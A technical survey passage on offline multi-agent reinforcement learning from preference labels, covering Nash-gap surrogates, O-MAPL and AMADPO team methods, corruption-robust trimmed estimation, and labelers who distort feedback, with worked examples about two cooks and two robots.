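Suppose two agents have three actions each and all payoffs lie between 0 and 5. The data cover an equilibrium in which both choose the first action and get 1, along with every deviation from it. They also show that both get 2 if both choose the second action, but not that an agent who switches from there to the third action gets 5. With low estimates of 0 for the unrecorded payoffs, neither agent appears to gain by leaving the second action, so the learning can stop there. The true gap and the surrogate are both 6. A search over all joint policies would have chosen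 the first action instead, because its surrogate is 0.

Nika and colleagues' proof assumes that the learned policy nearly minimises the surrogate over all joint policies, but the learning rule doesn't appear to ensure this. An engineer can guard against this problem by computing the surrogate for the learned policy. A large value is a reason not to trust the policy.

The cost of the whole algorithm is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but more slowly than an exponential. Nika and colleagues give it as

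$$O\Big((nd)^{\log(1/\epsilon)}+(T_1+nH)\big(\text{poly}(m,d,\tfrac1\epsilon)+HT_2\max_i|A_i|\big)\Big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the share of corrupted data, $m$ is now the number of comparisons, and $T_1$ is the number of steps in the reward search. Only the first term is not polynomial. With 5 agents, 20 features and natural logarithms, it is about 1.6 billion for $\epsilon=0.01$ and 65 trillion for $\epsilon=0.001$. It seems to come from the robust estimation that protects against corruption, since the Hedge rounds appear only in the second term.

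The formula also leaves out the computation needed to average each agent's payoffs over the others' joint actions. With ten agents and five actions each, the other nine have almost 2 million joint actions in every state. Sampling them would take less computation but would add error. Nika and colleagues report no experiments, so nobody knows how the method performs in practice.

### What coordination the policy needs

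The Hedge procedure outputs an average of joint policies, which the agents must carry out together. Suppose the first cook took the stove and the second took the sink in half the rounds, and they swapped in the other half. Averaging the joint policies gives the coin toss from the first example, which is worth 3 to each cook. If the engineer instead averaged each cook's policy separately, each cook would go to the stove half the time, regardless of where the other went. Each would then get 1.75, but either could get 2.5 by always going to the stove if the other's policy stayed the same.

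The agents therefore need a shared source of randomness. In Yorulmaz and Basar's definition, a random seed is drawn at the start of an episode, and throughout the episode every agent's actions may depend on that seed and on the history so far. Two robots could share a seed without communicating during a shift if the engineer installed the same list of random numbers in both.

Such a list creates a new opportunity to deviate. In the earlier arrangement, a signal sends both cooks to the stove in half of the shifts and splits them in the rest. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium worth 2 to each cook. But an owner whose robot holds the whole list knows in advance which shifts will be crowded, so she could reprogram the robot to go to the sink in those shifts and raise its average to 2.5. If owners can read the list, the plan needs to be an equilibrium for every value of the signal. A coin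 toss between the two splits meets this requirement.

### Value decomposition with a penalty for rare actions

For their experiments, Zhang and colleagues replace the exact algorithm with a method that can handle neural networks and long episodes. It adds up the agents' fitted rewards and trains a value-decomposition network on the total. The network represents the value of a joint action as a sum with one term per agent:

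$$Q(s,\mathbf a)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}Q_i(s,a_i)$$

Each agent can then choose the action with the highest $Q_i$, and together these choices maximise the sum. For five agents with four actions each, this requires 20 values in total instead of 1,024.

To discourage behaviour that the data hardly show, Zhang and colleagues train a second network to imitate the recorded agents. It estimates the probability $\pi_b(s,\mathbf a)$ of each joint action in each state. The quantity to maximise is

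$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_{\text{std}}(s_h,\mathbf a_h)+\beta\log\pi_b(s_h,\mathbf a_h)\Big]$$

where $r_{\text{std}}$ is the sum of the agents' rewards after standardisation and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is close to 0 for common actions and strongly negative for rare ones. The penalty cannot exceed 10 per step.

Zhang and colleagues varied $\beta$ on their most diverse datasets, using simulated labels and ten training runs per setting. The second column, derived from the cap, shows how common a joint action must be to avoid the full penalty.

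| $\beta$ | Full penalty below a probability of | Overcooked | Tag | Spread | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no penalty | 0.0 | 4.1 | −22.6 | −19.7 |
| 0.1 | practically zero | 0.0 | 4.3 | −22.0 | −19.4 |
| 1 | 0.005% | 149.5 | 11.0 | −20.8 | −18.9 |
| 10 | 37% | 238.9 | 28.9 | −20.5 | −18.3 |
| 100 | 90% | 240.0 | 29.5 | −20.4 | −18.5 |

Without the penalty, the agents never scored in Overcooked and caught few targets in Tag. With a penalty strength of $\beta=10$, they scored about 239 in Overcooked and 29 in Tag. The penalty had a much smaller effect in Spread and Reference. At $\beta=1$, the Overcooked results varied widely between runs (±86.7), so a moderate penalty worked in some runs and failed in others. Zhang and colleagues recommend a value between 10 and 100 and say that large values are safe because of the cap.

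The cap also changes the effect of a large penalty. At $\beta=10$, any joint action to which the imitation network assigns a probability below 37% loses 10 points, while each agent's standardised reward typically varies by about 1. This gives the agents a strong incentive to stay in states where the recorded behaviour was predictable, which in these datasets are mostly the states the experts visited. Much of the improvement may therefore come from imitating experts. A comparison with training on the penalty alone would show how much the preferences contributed.

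The penalty may also help explain why expert recordings alone gave poor results in Overcooked. Offline value learning usually trains only on recorded transitions. If Zhang and colleagues' method does too, an action that never appears in the data never receives the penalty, and its value is whatever the network extrapolates. Recordings of a novice working with an expert contain poor actions in the middle of a shift, so the penalty can apply to them.

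This kind of pessimism works for a team but cannot test for an equilibrium, because it lowers the value of rare behaviour in deviations as well as in the plan. It therefore hides the profitable deviations that the surrogate is designed to expose.

Summing the rewards also changes the goal to finding a team optimum, which need not be a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game. In the worktop example, maximising the sum would have both cooks clean, and the Nash gap would be 4 even with perfect data.

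Value decomposition can miss even the team optimum, because a sum of separate terms cannot represent how the value of one cook's position depends on the other's. In the game with the stove and the sink, the total reward is 2 if both cooks are at the stove, 6 if they split up and 0 if both are at the sink. If the data contain all four combinations equally often, the best-fitting sum assigns these outcomes 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5. Each cook's term is higher for the stove, so both go there and earn 2 instead of 6. In longer tasks, the agents can often avoid such collisions by reacting to each other's positions.

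An engineer can still use a policy trained this way as a candidate. Minimising the surrogate over all joint policies is infeasible, but she can compute it for a short list that includes the trained policy, the cooks' usual routine and the output of Optimistic Hedge. The first inequality of the proof applies to each of them, so a small surrogate limits what any owner could gain by deviating. In large environments, it is hard to obtain low and high estimates that she can trust, because the theory derives them for linear models and neural networks have no comparable guarantee.

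## Learning team policies without a reward model

When all the agents share one reward, an algorithm can train their policies directly on the preference labels, without first fitting a reward model. Each pair of recordings then needs only one label, for the team's result. This method cannot be used when the agents have different interests.

### Two conventions

Suppose one restaurant now owns both robots. The first cooks the dishes and the second carries them out, so both must use the same handover point. The hatch is quicker than the counter, but the food goes cold if the robots choose different places. The table shows the team reward.

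| | Second robot at the hatch | Second robot at the counter |
|---|---|---|
| First robot at the hatch | 2 | 0 |
| First robot at the counter | 0 | 1 |

As with the old and new menus, both matching choices are Nash equilibria, because a robot that switches alone cuts the reward to 0. In a third equilibrium, each robot independently uses the hatch a third of the time, and the team's average reward is 2/3. A team can get stuck in either of the two worse equilibria.

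### Replacing the reward with action values

O-MAPL, the method of Bui and colleagues, starts from an objective that subtracts a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour:

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,\mathbf a_t)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\mathbf a_t|s_t)}{\mu(\mathbf a_t|s_t)}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the behaviour policy, $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and the temperature $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

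The solution uses the soft action-value function $Q(s,\mathbf a)$, which is the reward for a joint action plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The value of a state is

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_{\mathbf a}\mu(\mathbf a|s)\,e^{Q(s,\mathbf a)/\beta}$$

This lies between the average $Q$ of the recorded joint actions and the highest. The best team policy is then

$$\pi^*(\mathbf a|s)=\mu(\mathbf a|s)\,e^{(Q(s,\mathbf a)-V(s))/\beta}$$

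It keeps the recorded behaviour but makes joint actions more likely if their $Q$ is above $V$ and less likely if it is below.

Most algorithms begin with the reward and compute $Q$ from it. Bui and colleagues go the other way and write the reward in terms of $Q$:

$$r(s,\mathbf a)=Q(s,\mathbf a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

If carrying out a dish has a $Q$ of 3 and the next state is worth 2, with $\gamma=1$, the reward for carrying it out must be 1. Every $Q$ corresponds to exactly one reward function, so the algorithm can put the reward computed from $Q$ into the Bradley–Terry formula, look for the $Q$ that makes the labels most probable, and derive the policy from it.

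$V$ must stay consistent with $Q$ during training, but the sum in its definition runs over all joint actions. O-MAPL avoids the sum by minimising a second loss, which needs only recorded actions:

$$J(V)=\mathbb E_{\mu}\Big[e^{(Q-V)/\beta}-\frac{Q-V}{\beta}-1\Big]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\mathbb E_\mu[e^{(Q-V)/\beta}]=1$, which is the definition of $V$ rearranged. Training alternates between the two losses.

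If $\gamma=1$, the environment is deterministic, and two episodes start in the same state, the values of the intermediate states cancel when the algorithm adds up each episode's rewards. The difference between the two totals then depends only on the sums of $\beta\log(\pi^*/\mu)$. Fitting the labels therefore raises the probability of preferred episodes, relative to the recordings, more than that of rejected ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method for training language models, works on the same principle.

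Bui and colleagues also add the term $-\tfrac12x^2+x$ for each estimated reward $x$, to stop the rewards growing without limit. They need such a limit because their rule-based labels always favour the recording from the better dataset, and labels that never disagree imply an infinite difference in reward. The fitted rewards are still extreme, averaging 9.25 for preferred episodes and −8.36 for rejected ones on a StarCraft map where 2 units fight 64. Under Bradley–Terry, a judge facing that difference would pick the worse episode about once in 44 million comparisons, so the fitted rewards are not a useful measure of strength of preference.

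### Why the team value is a weighted sum

A single $Q$ for every joint action would be too large to learn. O-MAPL gives each agent its own local values, $q_i$ and $v_i$, and combines them with learned weights that cannot be negative:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s,\mathbf a)=\sum_i w_i\,q_i(s_i,a_i)+b,\qquad V_{\text{tot}}(s)=\sum_i w_i\,v_i(s_i)+b'$$

Here $s_i$ is the part of the state that agent $i$ observes. The value-decomposition network used by Zhang and colleagues is the special case in which every weight is 1.

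The sum is linear, so each estimated reward is linear in the local values. This makes the fit to the labels concave, as in the logistic regression for rewards. The second loss is convex in $v_i$ for a similar reason.

A second layer in the mixing network breaks this. Such layers often use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose one agent's $v$ passes through it to become the team value, and the correct team value is 1. Every negative $v$ gives a team value of 0, so the loss is flat there and starts to fall only once $v$ is above 0. Training that starts at a negative $v$ gets no signal about which way to move. Bui and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which two-layer mixing overfitted small offline datasets.

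The claim that concavity guarantees unique convergence is too strong. The proof treats the local values and the weights separately, but the algorithm learns both at once, and their product isn't concave. A weight of 1 with a local value of 4 gives the same team value as a weight of 4 with a local value of 1, while the midpoint, 2.5 and 2.5, gives 6.25 instead of 4. Linear mixing removes one problem, but the local values also come from neural networks, and the fit isn't concave in their parameters.

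It also has a drawback. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares four ways to build a team value, notes that a fully centralised value captures all the dependencies between agents directly, while a linear sum removes the coupling between them from the gradients. In the version of O-MAPL that Bui and colleagues actually run, the weights and $b$ can depend on the joint action, so the hatch can add more to the team value when the other robot is there too.

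### Separate policies from a team value

The robots must act independently, so the algorithm still has to divide the team policy into one policy per agent. O-MAPL uses weighted imitation, which chooses each $\pi_i$ to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{\mu}\Big[e^{(Q_{\text{tot}}(s,\mathbf a)-V_{\text{tot}}(s))/\beta}\,\log\pi_i(a_i|s_i)\Big]$$

Each agent copies its own recorded actions, giving more weight to those it took when the whole team was doing well.

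Bui and colleagues prove that if every agent solves its own imitation problem, the resulting policies together solve the team's imitation problem. They call this global–local consistency, meaning that the local policies are consistent with the globally optimal one. The proof relies on the team policy being a product of the agents' policies. Its logarithm is therefore the sum of the logarithms of those policies, so the team's objective splits into one independent part per agent.

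The example with two conventions shows how much this guarantees. Suppose both robots used the hatch in half of the recordings and the counter in the other half, with no mismatches. Suppose also that the algorithm has learned the correct values, 2 for the hatch and 1 for the counter, and that the temperature is 1. Then $V=\ln\big((e^2+e)/2\big)\approx1.62$, so a recording at the hatch has weight $e^{2-1.62}\approx1.46$ and one at the counter has weight $e^{1-1.62}\approx0.54$. Each robot learns to use the hatch with probability $1.46/(1.46+0.54)\approx0.73$. The robots choose independently, so they choose different places with probability $2\times0.73\times0.27$, or 39%.

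| Policy | Mismatches | Average team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot copies its recorded actions, unweighted | 50% | 0.75 |
| Each robot uses weighted imitation | 39% | 1.14 |
| The recorded robots | 0% | 1.50 |
| Best team policy $\pi^*$, carried out jointly | 0% | 1.73 |
| Both robots always at the hatch | 0% | 2.00 |

The trained robots earn less reward than the robots they learned from. They aren't at an equilibrium either, because one robot could raise the team reward to 1.46 by always going to the hatch. Counting both robots' gains, the Nash gap is 0.64.

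The theorem is nevertheless correct that no other pair of independent policies scores higher on the imitation objective. That objective requires the policies to give some probability to everything in the recordings, so two robots that always used the hatch would score minus infinity for giving no probability to the recorded shifts at the counter. The theorem does not guarantee anything about the return.

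A judge comparing the two conventions would also prefer the hatch 73% of the time, since their rewards differ by 1. At this temperature, with evenly split recordings, each robot chooses each convention as often as the judge would.

Lowering the temperature to $\beta=0.5$ makes each robot use the hatch 88% of the time and raises the team's earnings to 1.57. At $\beta=0.25$, each uses it 98% of the time and the team earns 1.93, but the better recordings count about 55 times as much as the others, so small errors in $Q$ have large effects. If both conventions were worth 2, no temperature would help, because the weights would be equal and the robots would mismatch half the time. Having each robot always take its most probable action would solve the original example, but in a larger game the agents' most probable actions may never have occurred together.

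Imitation keeps each agent to actions that it took in the recordings, but it can still produce combinations of actions that no recording contains, which is another coverage problem. The problem disappears if the recorded agents acted independently in each state and the weights in the sum don't depend on their actions. The best team policy is then a product of separate policies, and weighted imitation finds it. Bui and colleagues say that each agent's policy in this case still reflects its teammates' values through a correction factor. But the teammates' terms appear in both the numerator and the denominator of their formula and cancel, so teammates influence an agent's policy only through the training of its local values and weights.

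In long tasks, an agent can often see where a teammate is heading and adjust, so a real team would probably be less affected than the two robots. Measuring the difference would require experiments.

### Results in StarCraft and simulated robots

Bui and colleagues tested O-MAPL on 19 StarCraft battles, with a separate agent controlling each unit, and on three simulated robots, with different agents controlling different parts. Each StarCraft task had 2,000 labelled pairs and each robot task had 1,000. One set of labels followed the rule about dataset quality. For StarCraft, GPT-4o produced a second set by choosing between summaries of how two battles ended, at a total cost of about $42.

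They compared O-MAPL with four simpler methods:

- behaviour cloning, which imitates the preferred episodes
- a two-phase method, which fits a reward and then trains a team on it with an offline algorithm called OMIGA
- an independent version, in which each agent learns from the labels as if it were alone
- a plain-sum version, identical to O-MAPL except that every mixing weight is 1

The table gives win rates in per cent with standard deviations. The first three rows are typical or favourable to O-MAPL, and in the last four the plain sum matches or beats it. Protoss, Terran and Zerg are the game's factions.

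| Task | Behaviour cloning | Two-phase | Plain sum | O-MAPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units against 64 | 59.6 ± 25.0 | 63.5 ± 24.0 | 71.1 ± 22.0 | 74.4 ± 24.7 |
| Protoss, 10 against 11 | 12.7 ± 17.4 | 18.6 ± 18.8 | 22.3 ± 21.0 | 30.7 ± 19.8 |
| Zerg, 20 against 20 | 19.9 ± 21.0 | 5.7 ± 10.9 | 22.5 ± 21.4 | 24.8 ± 20.8 |
| Corridor | 89.3 ± 15.5 | 49.0 ± 22.8 | 93.9 ± 11.6 | 93.2 ± 13.5 |
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 38.1 ± 24.2 | 49.0 ± 28.2 | 54.5 ± 25.9 | 54.3 ± 24.2 |
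| Terran, 10 against 11 | 10.2 ± 15.4 | 11.3 ± 15.3 | 18.2 ± 19.4 | 18.2 ± 18.7 |
| Zerg, 20 against 23 (GPT-4o labels) | 15.8 ± 18.5 | 13.7 ± 17.4 | 16.4 ± 19.9 | 16.0 ± 19.4 |

The large spreads are probably a poor measure of how much the four training runs differed. If each measurement averaged four battles, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 25 percentage points at a 50% win rate, and most of the reported spreads are close to what this calculation gives. The comparison across tasks is more informative. With rule-based labels, O-MAPL beat the plain sum on 16 of the 19 tasks, tied on one and lost on two. This is too consistent to be chance, but the average lead is only 2.6 percentage points.

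Over the same 19 tasks, the average win rates were 35.1% for O-MAPL, 32.5% for the plain sum, 25.8% for behaviour cloning, 24.4% for the two-phase method and 22.8% for the independent version. The plain sum had most of O-MAPL's advantage over the two-phase method, and the learned weights added a little more. The plain sum's advantage may not come from skipping the reward model, because the two-phase method also used a different learning algorithm. On average, the two-phase method did no better than behaviour cloning, which imitates the preferred episodes.

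O-MAPL had the highest average return in all three robot tasks, but its lead was clear only for the one-legged hopper, at 1,114 ± 154 against 890 ± 89 for the two-phase method. For the four-legged ant it was 1,406 ± 164 against 1,376 ± 142 for the plain sum, and for the half-cheetah 4,382 ± 190 against 4,288 ± 273. Bui and colleagues report that the recorded episodes averaged 1,354 for the hopper, 1,515 for the ant and 1,641 for the half-cheetah. O-MAPL's average return was therefore lower than that of the recordings on the hopper and the ant, but far higher on the half-cheetah.

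### Adding a label for each agent

O-MAPL learns only from a team label, so its weighted imitation copies a bad player in a preferred recording along with the rest. Kou and colleagues address this with agent-aware multi-agent direct preference optimisation (AMADPO). It needs a label for each agent as well as the team label, so it requires more labelling than O-MAPL.

AMADPO first trains a preference predictor on the labelled pairs. The predictor gives each agent in a recording a score $\rho_i$, and it also supplies team labels for a larger set of unlabelled pairs. AMADPO uses the scores only to decide which recording is better and how much each agent's part in it should count. The predictor has much the same form as a reward model, but AMADPO does not train the agents to maximise its scores.

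The policies then learn from a measure of how far each agent's policy $\pi_i$ is from its recorded play over $T$ steps:

$$d_i(\tau)=-\frac{\alpha}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_i(a_{t,i}|o_{t,i})}{\mu_i(a_{t,i}|o_{t,i})}$$

Here $o_{t,i}$ is what agent $i$ observes at step $t$, $\mu_i$ is a model of its recorded behaviour and $\alpha$ sets the scale. The distance falls as the policy makes the recorded actions more likely. With $D(\tau)=\sum_i\omega_i(\tau)\,d_i(\tau)$ for the weighted distance of the whole team, the loss for a preferred recording $\tau^+$ and a rejected one $\tau^-$ is

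$$-\log\frac{e^{-D(\tau^+)}}{e^{-D(\tau^+)}+\lambda\,e^{-D(\tau^-)}}$$

Minimising the loss moves the policies towards the preferred recording and away from the rejected one. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the rejected recording matters.

The weights $\omega_i$ divide influence among the agents. In the preferred recording, they are proportional to $e^{\rho_i/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ controls how strongly they favour high scores $\rho_i$. In the rejected recording, they are proportional to $e^{-\rho_i/\kappa}$, so the agents with the lowest scores count most.

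Suppose three agents have scores of 2, 2 and 0 in the preferred recording and 0, 0 and 2 in the rejected one, with $\kappa=1$. In both recordings, the first two agents get weights of 47% each and the third gets 6%. The first two therefore learn strongly to repeat their good play and avoid their bad play. The third hardly learns to copy its poor play in the preferred recording or to avoid its good play in the rejected one.

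The loss doesn't quite match Kou and colleagues' claim that the method learns from good agents in both recordings. Every weight is positive, so training still pushes the third agent's policy weakly away from its good play in the rejected recording. To learn that play, the agent needs another pair in which the play appears in the preferred recording.

Robots trained with AMADPO can also follow different conventions. Suppose 73% of the labels favour the hatch, both robots have equal weights, and $\alpha=\lambda=1$. If the robots start from the recorded behaviour and learn at the same pace, each again ends up using the hatch 73% of the time. If the predictor instead marks the hatch as better in every pair, continued training moves both robots towards always using it, so removing the noise from the labels helps them coordinate in this case.

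### Results with uneven teams

Kou and colleagues tested AMADPO on the same 24 mixed-skill StarCraft datasets they used to compare reward models. Each dataset has 500 labelled pairs and 3,000 unlabelled ones. A script assigned the team labels based on the true reward and the agent labels based on which agent ran the stronger policy.

AMADPO's reported returns average 9.6 over the 24 datasets. CPL and DPPO, two single-agent forms of direct preference optimisation adapted to teams, averaged 7.1 and 6.1, and the best two-phase method averaged 5.5. AMADPO had the highest return of any preference method on 17 datasets. Some of its wins were large, such as 13.7 against 7.8 for the next-best preference method on the medium-quality corridor data. It lost on the other seven, for example by 8.6 to 11.1 against a two-phase method on the smallest map.

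AMADPO also beat ICQ, the offline algorithm trained on the true reward, on 19 of the 24 datasets. This result is less surprising because the true reward is for the whole team, while AMADPO receives extra information about which agents played well. The scores are returns, so they don't show how often any of the teams won.

The follow-up tests deserve some caution. Reversing the weights for rejected recordings appears to matter a good deal, raising the score from 6.8 to 9.5 on one dataset and from 4.8 to 6.9 on another. But the four scores listed for AMADPO without the reversal also appear, with two swapped, in a separate test of a different distance measure, which suggests a copying error. In the main results, behaviour cloning has identical scores and spreads on two maps. Kou and colleagues describe the method as robust to $\kappa$ within a narrow range, although changing $\kappa$ from 0.5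 to 2 raised one score from 5.4 to 8.6.

O-MAPL and AMADPO were both tested on three of the same maps, but their datasets differ in quality and labels, so the published scores can't show which method is better.

### Later work and teams of language models

Research since then has mostly moved away from fixed data. Bui, Mai and Nguyen's next study, *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trains agents online. Mu and colleagues, who cite both O-MAPL and AMADPO, also train agents online.

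*DLM* (2026), a later offline method similar in approach, trains a language model to make decisions for several agents from recorded play. Its preference stage uses no human comparisons. Successful recordings count as preferred and failed ones as rejected, and a handwritten rule supplies the reward. An action that matches the recorded one earns a score attached to that recording, a different but permitted action earns 0, and an action that the environment doesn't allow earns −1. The stated reason for using a rule instead of a learned reward model is that rewards are difficult to estimate in offline multi-agent tasks.

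Offline preference training is already routine for a single language model. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains an agent to carry out research tasks. The agent makes several attempts at each task, and another language model scores them. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gives four pairs per task, and about 21,000 pairs remain after filtering. DPO then trains the agent on these pairs without collecting new attempts.

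In principle, the same method extends to a team whose members write in turn. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of the probabilities of its messages, each given everything written before it, so its logarithm is a sum with one part per model. Because the DPO loss applies the logistic function to the whole sum, it doesn't split into a separate problem for each model, unlike O-MAPL's imitation objective. But taking turns gives the team an advantage over the two robots, because the second model reads the first one's message before it answers. If the first proposes the hatch 73% of the time and the second always agrees, as in the recordings, they never mismatch and the team earns 1.73 instead of 1.14. Models that must answer at the same moment can mismatch, as the two robots do.

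Turn-taking doesn't solve the credit assignment problem. A single label for a long transcript still rewards a bad message in a good conversation, and correcting this would require something like Kou and colleagues' agent labels. Fixed transcripts also go out of date during training. Once the first model writes differently, the second model's recorded replies respond to messages the first no longer sends. Liu and colleagues keep the replies current by collecting new comparisons as their models change, but this requires interaction, which a fixed dataset rules out.

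## Corrupted and strategic labels

The calculations so far have treated the labels as honest. The Bradley–Terry model allows for random error, but not for tampered labels or for a judge who distorts his answers to make the resulting policy favour him.

More data reduces random error but doesn't fix the other two problems. Suppose a faulty script reverses 5 of the second cook's 100 labels, all of them from the sink to the stove. The count for the sink falls from 73 to 68, and the fitted difference in reward falls from 0.99 to ln(68/32), or 0.75. If he labelled 10,000 pairs and the script reversed the same share, the standard error would fall from 0.23 to about 0.02, but the estimate would still be 0.75. Reversals change the estimate more when the labels are lopsided. If 95 of 100 labels favour one of the first cook's shifts, reversing 5 of them lowers the estimate from 2.94 to 2.20.

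### Trimmed estimation

Nika and colleagues assume that an attacker sees all $m$ comparisons and replaces up to a fraction $\epsilon < 1/2$ of them. The attacker may alter the recorded episodes as well as the labels. Each comparison carries one label per agent, so a single altered comparison can distort every agent's reward. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2024) had studied the same kind of corruption for a single agent.

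The first defence is to fit each agent's reward by trimmed maximum likelihood:

1. Split the comparisons into two halves. Use the first half to estimate how the feature differences vary, with a method that tolerates outliers.
2. Rescale the feature differences in the second half accordingly, and discard comparisons that lie far from the rest.
3. Set all the reward weights to zero.
4. Keep the fraction $1-\epsilon$ of comparisons whose labels are most probable under the current weights.
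5. Refit the weights to those comparisons, and repeat from step 4 until the fit stops improving by more than a set tolerance.

Suppose each extra dish is worth 1, and one record labels a shift with ten extra dishes as the worse of the two. An honest judge would give that label about once in 22,000 comparisons. In an ordinary logistic regression, this record lowers the weight for dishes as strongly as 37 correct labels on one-dish differences would raise it, but trimming removes the record early.

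Trimming works less well when the bad labels look like ordinary mistakes. In the second cook's 100 comparisons, the least probable labels are those in the minority, so trimming removes some of them whether or not they are honest. The table shows the effect of dropping five labels when the true difference is about 1.

| Labels for the sink | Ordinary estimate | Trimmed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 73 of 100, none altered | 0.99 | 1.20 |
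| 68 of 100, five altered towards the stove | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 78 of 100, five altered towards the sink | 1.27 | 1.52 |

Trimming limits the damage that corruption can do, but it can make an estimate worse, even on clean data. Setting $\epsilon$ far too high as a precaution makes the procedure discard honest disagreement.

### Robust values and worst-case rewards

If the data have uniform coverage, the trimmed weights are close to the true ones. The algorithm then minimises a surrogate for the Nash gap, much as Zhang and colleagues' method does. However, it fits the values with robust regression instead of ordinary least squares, because the attacker may also have altered the recorded next states.

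Under unilateral coverage, the weights can predict the labels well and still be far from the truth in directions that the data don't cover. Nika and colleagues therefore keep every set of weights that explains the labels almost as well as the trimmed estimate $\tilde\theta_i$ does:

$$\frac{2}{m}\sum_{(\tau,\tau',o)}\log\frac{\sigma(o\,\tilde\theta_i^{\top}x)}{\sigma(o\,\theta^{\top}x)}\le 6\epsilon H\sqrt d+\frac{2d}{m}\log\frac{Hm}{\delta}$$

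Here $x$ is the difference in features between the two episodes, $o$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the label, $d$ is the number of features, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. Only the second term on the right shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

The algorithm then searches this set for the rewards that make the Nash gap largest. It repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the gap, and returns to the set whenever a step leaves it. In a game with linear rewards, this direction for agent $i$ is the average features of play under that agent's best deviation, minus the average features of equilibrium play. The engineer knows neither average, so Nika and colleagues substitute the difference between the average features of the two behaviour policies that produced the episodes in each pair. They estimate this difference with a mean that resists outliers. They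 argue that the behaviour policies already cover the equilibrium and its deviations.

The substitute direction is the same for every agent and at every step of the search. If both episodes in each pair come from the same behaviour policy, the difference between the averages is zero, so the search has no direction to follow, even if the data cover everything. Good coverage doesn't obviously make the substitute accurate, because coverage depends on how varied the recorded features are and the substitute depends only on their averages.

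The single-agent proof does not extend easily to games. For one agent, Mandal and colleagues first used a gradient method whose error grows with $\epsilon^{1/4}$, then improved this to $\sqrt\epsilon$ with a primal-dual method, which solves for the policy and the worst-case reward together. Such methods work because one agent's value is linear in how often its policy visits each state and action. In a game, each agent's value depends on the product of everyone's policies, and the Nash gap also contains a separate best response for each agent. Nika and colleagues say that no comparable primal-dual theory exists for Markov games. They instead argue that, for any reward in the set, a policy that minimises the estimated gap has almost the same true gap as the covered equilibrium, so the search can use the equilibrium's gap as its target.

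### How the error grows with corruption

For $n$ agents and episodes of $H$ steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the summary bounds on the Nash gap are

$$\text{Uniform: }\Big(\frac1{\xi_R}+\frac1{\xi_P}\Big)Hn\,\epsilon^{1-o(1)}+\frac{H^2n\,p(d)}{\xi_P\sqrt m}$$

$$\text{Unilateral: }\Big(\frac1{\sqrt{C_R}}+\frac1{\sqrt{C_P}}+\frac1{\sqrt{T_1}}\Big)\Big(H^{5/2}n\,d^{3/4}\sqrt\epsilon+\frac{H^2n\,p(d)}{\sqrt m}\Big)$$

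The constants $\xi$ and $C$ measure coverage of rewards and transitions, $T_1$ is the number of search steps, and $p(d)$ is a power of the number of features. The efficient version is designed to find a coarse correlated equilibrium, and its bound is the unilateral bound plus a term for its learning rounds.

Both bounds grow in proportion to the number of agents. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the sampling term but does not change the corruption term. Doubling the episode length multiplies the corruption term in the unilateral bound by almost six.

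Ignoring constants, 1% corruption adds about 0.01 to the error under uniform coverage and 0.1 under unilateral coverage. The unilateral figure is larger because, without uniform coverage, the robust regression guarantees only that the average squared error is of order $\epsilon$, so the error is of order $\sqrt\epsilon$. By the same estimate, corruption outweighs sampling error after roughly 10,000 comparisons under uniform coverage and 100 under unilateral coverage. Beyond that point, it is better to spend money on cleaner labels than on additional ones.

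These figures show how the bounds scale and don't predict the actual error. The full theorem for uniform coverage multiplies $\epsilon$ by $\exp\big(H+\sqrt{\log(n/2\delta\epsilon)}\big)$, but the summary omits $\exp(H)$, which is about 150 for 5 steps and 22,000 for 10. Long episodes can differ so much in reward that the labels almost always agree, and a few altered labels then shift the estimate a lot. The remaining factor is about 16 for two agents with 1% corruption and $\delta=0.05$, which alone raises 0.01 to 0.16. The theorem also requires on the order of $dH^{3/2}/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, which is more than two million for 20 features, 5 steps and 1% corruption.

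The engineer must supply $\epsilon$, which she rarely knows, and features in which rewards and transitions are linear. The honest labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model. Near-linear dependence on $\epsilon$ is the best possible under uniform coverage, but Nika and colleagues leave open whether anyone can improve on $\sqrt\epsilon$ under unilateral coverage. Their paper contains no experiments.

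### Judges who want a particular result

The labels must reflect the owners' interests, but the owners also have the most to gain from distorting the labels. Trimming offers little protection because an owner can label every pair as if she had a different reward, and her labels will fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. She also supplies all the labels for her robot, so she may alter far more than the half that the corruption model allows.

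Suppose the two owners must accept one of two plans, and the engineer chooses the plan with the higher total reward.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| First owner's true value | 1 | 2 |
| Second owner's true value | 3 | 1 |
| **True total** | **4** | **3** |
| First owner's value after exaggeration | 1 | 4 |
| **Total after exaggeration** | **4** | **5** |

With honest labels, the first owner would favour Plan B in 73% of comparisons, and the engineer would choose Plan A. If she favours Plan B 95% of the time, her fitted advantage from Plan B rises from 1 to 3, and the engineer chooses Plan B. Compared with Plan A, she gains 1 and the second owner loses 2. A judge who is unusually consistent causes the same distortion without intending to.

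*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the welfare-maximising method of Zhong and colleagues and a method that maximises the smallest value are both open to this kind of manipulation. In the worst case, one dishonest labeler can reduce the welfare of the chosen policy almost to zero. Measuring Nash welfare from a disagreement point removes the benefit of exaggerating every value by the same factor, but an owner can still overstate what she would get without an agreement.

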